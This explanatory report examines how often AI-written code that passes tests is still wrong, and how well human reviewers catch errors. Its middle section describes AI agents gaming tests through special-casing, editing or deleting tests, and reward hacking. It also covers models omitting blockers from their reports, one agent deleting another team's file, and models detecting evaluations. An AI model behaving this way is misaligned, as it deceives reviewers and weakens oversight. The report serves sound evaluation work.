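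Zhao and colleagues give a real example in which an AI wrote the tests. A method in a widely used Java library was meant to report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several types of object, and the buggy version wrongly reported that "abc" in one type differed from "abc" in another. A model given the repaired method wrote a test that checked that the two were equal. Given the buggy method and the same instructions, the model wrote a test that checked that they were different. The second test passes on the buggy code and would fail on the repaired code.

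The models in this study received the method and some of the surrounding code, but no separate statement of what the method should do. A person in that position might well make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which models still exposed some bugs from faulty code, though less often, and other work in which documentation helped models infer the intended behaviour. This suggests that an easy precaution is to give whoever writes the tests the original request and, if possible, to keep the finished code from them.

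Having someone else write the tests could help catch misread requirements. Suppose, for illustration, that developers misread one requirement in 20. If the same person writes the code and the tests, the tests will probably pass in all of those cases. If a second person writes the tests and independently misreads one requirement in 20, both will be wrong about only one in 400.

Different programmers' errors are not fully independent. Butler and Finelli discuss having three teams write the same program and letting the system act on the majority answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, and the versions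 failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A test's expected result is in effect a small second version of the program, worked out for one input, so the same warning applies to tests. A separate tester will catch some misreadings that the author would miss, but fewer than the one-in-400 figure implies. If the specification is misleading, the author and the tester may both misread it in the same way. Two copies of one AI model have had the same training, so their mistakes probably overlap more than two people's would.

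### What different kinds of testing catch

Testing is much better at finding errors when outputs are checked against something other than one author's list of expected results. The table compares several ways of doing this on `is_leap` and on the library's original late-fee function, which gave a negative fee for an early return.

| Method | What counts as a failure | Wrong leap years | Negative late fee |
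| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression testing | A result that used to be right has changed | Missed if the bug was there from the start | Missed if the bug was there from the start |
| Property-based testing | An output breaks a general rule | Found if the rule is strong enough | Found with "no fee is below zero" |
| Fuzzing | The program crashes, hangs or misuses memory | Missed | Missed |
| Differential testing | Two programs give different results | Found if the other program is right | Found if the other program is right |

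Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything. The tests compare the program's behaviour with what people accepted earlier, so regression testing takes little effort and is very good at catching side effects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) provides some evidence of its value. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which AI tools repair reported problems in real Python projects. The benchmark ran only the test files that developers had modified when they made the original repair. Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests on repairs by three tools, and on average 7.8% of the repairs that had passed now failed. A team that reruns its whole suite before merging would have caught these failures without writing new tests.

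In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool such as Hypothesis (for Python) generates inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. For the late-fee function, the rule "no fee is below zero" is enough to expose the bug. The book comes back early in about half of all random pairs of dates, so a run of ten tests would miss the bug only about once in a thousand times. The developer doesn't have to think of early returns or calculate any fees by hand.

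The rule still has to come from someone who understands the problem. "Any 400 years in a row contain exactly 97 leap years" exposes the bug in `is_leap` on the first try, because the function finds 100. "Any eight years in a row contain a leap year" is also true, but the faulty function satisfies it too, so checking it would not reveal the bug. A developer who has forgotten that most century years are not leap years might propose "every fourth year is a leap year", which the faulty function satisfies and a correct one would eventually violate.

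Fuzzing needs even less knowledge of what the program is for. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watches for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Many fuzzers also track coverage, and when an input reaches new code, they keep it and try variations on it. This is a better use of coverage than treating it as a target. Fuzzing is especially good at finding security holes in code that reads untrusted files or network traffic. But `is_leap` returns `True` or `False` for every whole number, so a fuzzer could run it for years without reporting a wrong answer.

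Differential testing gives two programs the same inputs and compares their outputs. Comparing `is_leap` with the leap-year function in Python's standard library on all 201 years would take a fraction of a second and reveal both errors. A difference shows that at least one program departs from what somebody intended, or that the specification allows both answers, so a person may still have to decide which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the two programs share an ancestor. Bentley's binary search and the one in Java's library had the same overflow, and both gave the right answer on arrays small enough for the tests of the time.

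## How often is AI-written code wrong although its tests pass?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects. Among AI-written repairs that passed its tests, roughly one in nine or more was wrong, and maintainers would have rejected about half. Those figures come from agents of 2024 and 2025. Today's agents are much stronger, but on a newer benchmark of whether changes are fit to merge, the best reported score in November 2026 was just under 50%.

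### Comparing AI repairs with the developers' own

People had already fixed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, so researchers can compare an AI tool's repair with the one the developers merged. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of passing repairs failed the projects' other tests. They also used differential testing to look for errors that none of the existing tests would catch. They had an AI model write tests meant to pass on one repair and fail on the other, then ran each test 20 times on both repairs and discarded any with unstable results.

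Of the 877 passing repairs by three AI tools, 260 (30%) behaved differently from the developers' repair in at least one of these tests. A difference isn't always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand.

| Verdict | Repairs |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong: fixed the problem but broke something else | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed the problem for only some inputs | 6 |
| Wrong: made an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
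| Wrong: contained a plain coding mistake | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide from the available information | 51 |

One of the wrong repairs was to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when users switched off automatic evaluation, it also rejected points with ordinary coordinates. The AI tool's repair skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points worked again and the benchmark's tests passed, but SymPy would now also accept imaginary coordinates in that mode. Half of the 22 wrong repairs would have passed every test the developers had written. Eight were wrong because the tool had added something that was not in the developers' repair.

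The 51 undecided cases were undecided mostly because the correct behaviour was not fully specified. For example, in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, saving a certain kind of chart caused an error. One AI tool's repair stopped the error, but a chart loaded back from the file no longer had its canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. The developers' repair kept the canvas. Nobody had written down which behaviour users should get, so Wang and colleagues could not call the AI tool's repair wrong.

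They extrapolate from this sample, add the repairs that had failed the projects' other tests, and estimate that 11% of all passing repairs were wrong. If every undecided repair were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Both figures leave out errors that the generated tests did not expose, and both depend heavily on the judgement of one author, who consulted a colleague only on unclear cases.

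### Would the maintainers have merged it?

In March 2026 METR published a study that used a stricter standard, the decisions of the projects' maintainers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Of the pull requests they reviewed, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

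The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 from OpenAI. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. It did not tell the maintainers where any particular change came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had once merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how noisy such decisions are, and divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 68%. In METR's example, if the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Before the adjustment, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Even after it, they would not have merged roughly half of them.

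The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the 50% in the example anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty, so "about half" is only a rough figure.

METR also found that, on average, a model's adjusted share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, though Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer.

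The gap looks even larger when measured by task length. METR estimated how long a person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. METR considers the exact times shaky because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but it is confident that estimates based on tests are much too high. It found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, and the difference largely disappeared when it included only models that were the best of their time.

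The study put the agents at an important disadvantage compared with ordinary work, because each had a single attempt and could not revise its change after feedback. Human contributors usually go through several rounds. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompts would solve many of the problems. The study was lenient in other ways. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require, and told them that the changes had already passed some tests. The tasks were also small, and the developers' own repairs in the sample changed about 17 lines on average.

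### Rejected code and wrong code

Maintainers reject code for many reasons, and only some of them are errors. METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection and offered three categories:

- Core functionality: the change does not fix the problem, or it has bugs.
- Breaks other code: the change damages another part of the project.
- Code quality: the change is long-winded, ignores the project's conventions or is otherwise poorly written.

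Code in the last category may still do what it should. The mix of categories shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's code failed only on quality for many problems where earlier code had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code.

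So METR's figure of "half" overstates how often passing code was wrong, probably by more for the later models. Wang and colleagues studied different tools, but their lower estimate is consistent with this.

Fussiness does not explain the other rejections, however. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable. Even when METR counted every change rated above 80%, a mark that about 85% of the human changes reached, the models' scores were only about half of what their test results suggested.

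### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove unfair problems from an older set. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: some tests were faulty, and models had been trained on the answers.

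OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution did not need. For Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that called the function something else would fail.
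- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One SymPy task described a single fault in a function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had reached by then.

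Other estimates of unfair tests are lower. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of the problems. Epoch AI, which reports its own runs of the benchmark on a page titled *SWE-bench Verified*, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10% but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems and solutions were in the models' training data. Given a few hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or the wording of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` option, which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning referred to a particular version of the software in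 which the option had appeared.

A repair that a model reproduces from its training data is likely to be right, because people had already checked and merged it. So this contamination doesn't make the passing code wrong, but it makes the pass rate a poor predictor of how well the model will do on problems it hasn't seen.

In a benchmark score, the errors from overly strict tests and weak tests partly cancel out. This doesn't help a developer deciding whether to ship a change that has passed its tests, because overly strict tests of other changes don't make this one correct.

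### Grading whether a change is fit to merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to grade code as a maintainer would. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The instructions are short, and agents have to infer much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code.

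A submitted change has to fix the problem without breaking anything else, pass the project's automatic style checks and stay within the scope of the request. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, which catches tests that would pass whatever the program did. Maintainers marked a criterion as a "blocker" if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

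Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, to find weak spots in the grading. The author also wrote a correct solution that differed from the reference solution, to see whether the grading would wrongly reject it. Where a correct solution might use different names, an AI model adapts the tests to match them.

A maintainer might reject correct code because it makes a future bug more likely. For example, one task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Both routes currently lead to the same place, so the output is identical. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of that warning would end up there.

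Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has harder tasks than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both.

At release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra followed with 42.8%. Some models that had been close behind dropped much further, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Sol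 nearly matched the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra.

People could easily read 49.1% as the share of changes that maintainers would merge, but that share must be higher. Changes that fail a blocker contribute nothing, so the score can be broken down like this:

```
score  =  share that pass every blocker  ×  average score of those that pass
```

The average score of passing changes cannot exceed 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes must have passed every blocker, and at most 51% had a fault serious enough to stop a merge. If passing changes scored 85% on average, 58% of all changes would have passed. Some of the serious faults concerned scope or design rather than errors.

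The benchmark also doesn't show how often AI-written code is wrong in everyday work, because Cognition wanted tasks that the best models would find hard. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects against contamination but makes it difficult for outsiders to check the grading. Epoch AI rates version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an independent result on the newest models. Epoch AI gave six of them real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, though that standard covers more than whether code is correct.

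Merged human code is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged. Cognition reports that its checks often found subtle edge cases in the merged versions. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

### When an agent works towards the tests

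Most of these benchmarks hide their tests until the agent has finished. In ordinary work, an agent can usually run the tests repeatedly and can often edit them. Repeated attempts can produce wrong code that passes the tests, even if the agent does nothing improper.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 hard tasks, and each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct. Correct code always passes the tests, and 10% of wrong attempts also pass. The table compares making one attempt at each task with retrying from scratch until the tests pass.

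| Result | One attempt | Repeated until the tests pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and passing | 20 | 71 |
| Wrong but passing | 8 | 29 |
| Failing | 72 | 0 |

A passing change has a 29% chance of being wrong with or without repeated attempts. But after repeated attempts, the team has 29 wrong changes that look finished instead of 8, and no failures to show which tasks were difficult.

Real agents don't start afresh after each failure. They read which test failed and change the code accordingly. This often leads to a genuine repair, as it probably did for the Munich students who passed on their second request. But it can also produce code that fits the tests and nothing else. This function passes both of the library's original tests, for books three and 60 days late:

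```python
def late_fee(due, returned):
    if (returned - due).days == 3:
        return 75
    return 1000
```

It also charges $10 for a book returned on time. Programmers call this special-casing. An agent can also get wrong code to pass by changing an expected fee, deleting a failing test or altering the program that runs the tests. AI companies have reason to worry about this because they train coding models partly by rewarding attempts that pass tests, and an unnoticed shortcut that passes gets the same reward as honest work.

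Benchmarks have had to guard against agents looking up the answers. A project's records may contain the fix a human later made, so Epoch AI deletes all records from after the date of the problem and blocks internet access. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, needed similar protection. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the project's history from the agent and blocking access to GitHub.

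Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, and some models now do it far more often than others. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the first results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

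Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, so a rate of 0.8% probably represents only a few failures. Some scenarios don't involve gaming tests. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates help compare models, but they don't measure how often an agent will cheat on a typical coding task, where shortcuts may be less tempting or harder to find.

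In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models, in a simulation with over 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The comparison covers all kinds of misbehaviour and doesn't show whether either model's rate was high or low.

### Unfinished work reported as done

An agent can also mislead a reviewer by leaving something out of its report, without tampering with existing tests. Suppose the library asks an agent to stop charging for days when the building is closed, but the calendar file it is supposed to use is missing. The agent could make up a list of closed days, write tests that match the list and report that the work is finished without mentioning the missing file. The tests would pass, and the reviewer would have little reason to suspect that the dates were invented.

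In two of OpenAI's tests, its newest models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, covers the omissions in a chapter titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them.

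Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report from The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline omits what the model is being compared with. The starting rate also matters, because a rise from 1% to 2% would add one misleading report per hundred, while a rise from 20% to 40% would add twenty.

Low rates in such tests may also understate the rate in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated. A model that detects a test might behave better during it, although such signs alone do not prove that it does.

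Reviewers can catch some of these problems with little effort. They can look first at any changes the agent made to existing tests, and run the original tests on a copy that the agent cannot edit. A few extra tests that the agent has never seen would expose the special-cased late-fee function. An invented calendar is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know that the real one was missing.

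## How many errors do people catch when they review code?

In experiments, reviewers have caught between 3% and about two thirds of the errors that researchers knew were in the code. The rate depended mainly on the kind of error and on what the researchers told them to look for. When programmers judged short AI-written checks called assertions, they recognised about half of the wrong ones, and they were as confident when mistaken as when right.

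### What review comments can show

A review's detection rate is the share of the code's errors that reviewers report. A project's records usually show only the reported errors, because nobody knows what the reviewers missed. To measure the rate, researchers have to plant errors or use code whose errors they already know.

Much of the older research is about formal inspections, which Fagan described in 1976. A group met and went through a program line by line. Inspections were good at finding defects but slow, and most teams have replaced them with a lighter kind of review, in which colleagues read a change on screen when they have time and leave comments. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, warn that this change dropped the structure that kept inspections reliable. An inspection team's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to what one reviewer of a pull request will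 catch.

The lighter kind of review seems to focus less on errors than its users expect. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments that the researchers examined were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements, such as making code more readable or removing unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned errors of logic, mostly simple ones, and five concerned security.

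These are shares of comments, not detection rates, and a low share could just mean that the code had few defects, but the interviews suggest otherwise. Some developers complained that reviewers picked out formatting mistakes, because these were easy to spot, and missed real problems. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review.

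### Planted bugs and security holes

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' vacations. Most worked in software, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each person's version contained an ordinary bug in a corner case and one of two security holes.

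In the version given to 80 people, the security hole was an SQL injection, one of the best-known mistakes in web programming. The program inserted a user-supplied employee number directly into a database command, so an attacker could type text that changed what the command did. The version given to the other 66 people accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. The library's late-fee function had much the same flaw.

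After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a security hole, but not what kind, and asked anyone who had missed it to look again.

In the 2022 experiment, researchers split 150 participants into groups to test the effect of a prompt. The change was 160 lines of Java that registered users of a website, and it had two security flaws. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers told everyone to assume the code passed all its tests. They gave 33 people no further instructions and told another 41 that they were interested in security.

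| Planted error | Found in an ordinary review | Found with a security prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corner-case bug (2021) | 52% | no further finds |
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81%, counting both reviews |
| Unchecked quantity (2021) | 21% | 32%, counting both reviews |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 21% | 61% |

The two vulnerabilities in the 2021 experiment had the same cause, and programmers could fix both in the same way. Participants found the better-known one, an SQL injection, three times as often, which suggests that they were recognising a pattern they had learned more than working out what a user might enter. One participant called the SQL injection a textbook example, but most of the errors a reviewer needs to catch have no such example.

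In the 2022 experiment, a prompt multiplied the odds of finding a hole by eight, which Braz and colleagues report as making people eight times as likely to find one. The detection rate across both holes rose less, from 12% without a prompt to 54% with any of the three kinds of security instructions, or about four and a half times. That is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions, and it shows that many reviewers could recognise the problems but weren't looking for them. One reviewer who missed the logged password said they had been concentrating on structure and readability. Three others said that finding the password problem wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed that someone else would assess security separately.

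A prompt may also draw attention away from other errors. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who looked again reported the corner-case bug for the first time, and eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the corner-case bug for the security hole. The 2022 experiment couldn't measure whether people overlooked ordinary bugs while concentrating on security, because the change they reviewed contained none.

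Even reviewers hired to look for security holes miss some. Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Edmundson and colleagues, in which 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report something as a vulnerability.

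Reviewers at work often know the project, can ask the author what a line is for and will be affected by the result. The participants lacked these advantages, but they had only one change to read and could leave if they lost interest. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 165 finished it. The percentages are better evidence of which errors are hard to see than of how many errors reviewers catch in any particular company.

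### Judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true when the program runs and stops the program if it isn't. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. In the late-fee function, `assert fee >= 0` would have stopped the program before it paid the reader a dollar. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems write assertions along with their code, so that people can check a line or two about what the code should do instead of reading all of it. This works only if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

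In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (July 2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. They used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that OpenAI created to evaluate AI models. Each function came with a description and two postconditions, one correct and one wrong, which older OpenAI models had written. Participants saw one postcondition at a time, judged whether it described the function's behaviour correctly, and rated how complete it was and how confident they were.

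A postcondition counted as correct if it never raised an error when the function's result was right. In practice, an incorrect one could raise a false alarm about working code, and a developer who trusted it might break the code while trying to fix it.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions and 49% of the wrong ones. Overall, they did better than someone tossing a coin, who would get half of each kind right, but they still missed about half of the wrong postconditions.

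The gap was largest for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without repeats. Here is the correct postcondition, with the variables renamed:

```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))
```

The first half requires every returned element to be in both lists. In the second half, `set` removes repeats and `sorted` puts the elements in order, so the comparison holds only if the result was already sorted and had no repeats. Among the people who saw this version, 92% recognised it as correct. The wrong version looks just as reasonable:

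```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

If `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the function should return `[1]`. The postcondition goes through `a` and keeps each element that is also in `b` and occurs once in the result. It keeps both 1s and drops the 2, which isn't in `b`. This gives `[1, 1]`, which doesn't equal `[1]`, so the assertion raises an error even though the function is right. Only 10% of the people who saw this version recognised that the postcondition was wrong. Trying the two examples in the function's description would not have revealed the error, because neither has a repeated element in the first list.

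The correct postcondition is still incomplete, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Participants' ratings of completeness correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of deliberately planted bugs each correct postcondition could detect. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that people have an intuitive sense of completeness, but the correlation is too weak for anyone to rely on that sense when deciding whether a particular assertion checks enough.

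The researchers published results for five functions, the three with the biggest differences between the two versions and the two with the smallest.

| What the function does | Recognised the correct version | Recognised the wrong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the elements two lists share (`common`) | 92% | 10% |
| Says whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given limit | 77% | 18% |
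| Says whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18% | 82% |
| Says whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 75% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 60% |

About 14 people on average judged each version of a function, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, participants don't seem to have simply trusted whatever an AI had written. For the function about brackets, most people rejected the correct postcondition, and most also rejected the wrong one. Kaufman and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the overall gap: a bias towards accepting AI suggestions, and the greater effort of showing that a logical statement is wrong. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't separate the two.

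### Confidence, speed and explanations

Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly, so confidence gave no useful sign of which judgements were wrong. People's ratings of programs they had produced themselves, by contrast, tracked their performance a little.

Time spent was more informative. People who recognised a wrong postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. For correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). In the 2022 security experiment, too, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the logged password. This doesn't prove that telling reviewers to slow down would help, because people who already suspect an error may take longer in order to confirm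 it.

The researchers originally set out to study whether explanations in plain English help. They showed some postconditions without a comment and others with one of four kinds of AI-written comment. Exact comments described the postcondition faithfully, while the other three kinds left out a condition, added one, or did both. Before the experiment, the researchers registered their prediction that comments would make people more accurate, depending on the comment's quality.

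Comments had no overall benefit, and even exact ones didn't significantly improve accuracy, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on a postcondition that had one. Incomplete comments may have done harm. For the correct version of `common`, such a comment mentioned that the result is sorted and contains shared elements, but not that it has no repeats. Participants were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% with none, yet their average confidence was higher with an incomplete comment (4.25) than without one (3.99).

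There is fairly strong evidence that incomplete comments raise confidence, but weaker evidence that they reduce accuracy. Kaufman and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from 63% to 54% as anecdotal. The statistically significant difference they found was between incomplete and exact comments. Its p-value was 0.037, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and they did not correct for running multiple tests.

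None of general programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or practice in using AI predicted accuracy. Most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about programmers with 20 years. But it gives no reason to expect that a somewhat more senior reviewer would catch the errors that a junior one misses.

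Kaufman and colleagues found their main result, the gap between 74% and 49%, in an exploratory analysis after noticing it while studying comments. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, but a second experiment designed to test it would be valuable. The functions were only a few lines long. The researchers expect people to do worse on larger programs, which is plausible but untested. They also expect the results to hold for newer models because the study is about people. That is less certain, since newer models make different mistakes, which may be easier or harder to see.

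### What gets past a reviewer like this

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items, 20% of them wrong, and reviewers judge them as accurately as the participants judged assertions. This assumed error rate is higher than the one in nine that Wang and colleagues estimated for AI repairs that had passed their tests.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 592 | 208 | 800 |
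| Wrong | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| Total | 694 | 306 | 1,000 |

Of the 694 accepted items, 102 are wrong, which is just under 15%. The reviewers rejected half of the errors, but they also rejected 26% of the good items, so the accepted items are only a little more reliable than the original batch. If someone then rechecked the rejected items and restored all 208 good ones, the same 102 errors would remain, but they would make up 11% of the accepted items.

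The result changes with the share of items that are wrong to begin with:

| Wrong before review | Wrong among accepted items | Share of rejections that were mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 41% | 35% |
| 20% | 15% | 68% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 98% |

In the last row, 49 out of 50 objections are wrong. Reviewers would probably learn to object less often, so they would reject less good code but miss more errors. The rates from the experiment, where about half of the postconditions were wrong, are therefore unlikely to hold when errors are rare.

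A second reviewer, like a separate tester, helps less than one might expect, because some errors are hard for everyone. If each reviewer missed 51% of the wrong items and their misses were independent, both would miss 26% (0.51 × 0.51). The average miss rate for the wrong versions of the five functions in the earlier table is also 51%, but the individual rates range from 18% to 90%. Two reviewers would both miss the error in `common` 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90). Averaged over the five functions, both would miss 35% of the errors, even if neither influenced the other. The researchers picked those functions for being unusual, so this is only an illustration. If either reviewer could block a change, two reviewers would also reject more good items than one would.

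### When errors are rare

Errors were common in all of these experiments, and every change in the security studies contained at least one. A reviewer who has just approved 50 good changes in a row is in a very different situation. Research on other kinds of searching suggests that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when they rarely find it.

The clearest figures come from a game in which players looked for illegal items in X-ray images of bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, said players seemed to adjust their search to how often each item turned up, giving the rarest ones low priority.

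According to a grant summary on Grantome, experts who screen baggage, breast X-rays and samples for cervical cancer also missed more targets when targets were rare. Some misses in simple laboratory searches are hasty answers that people correct if they get a second chance. Others seem to happen because people stop looking too soon.

None of this work was about code. Reviewing a program takes reasoning, unlike spotting a knife in a picture, and the many kinds of error in a change have no fixed appearance. Still, the explanation would apply to anyone who learns from experience how much effort to put into looking. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Yu and colleagues in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In that study, the same reviewers approved more agent-written changes over time and commented less. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' changes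 may have improved enough to justify the approvals. Agarwal and colleagues also note that studies have reached different conclusions about whether human oversight of such changes is weakening.

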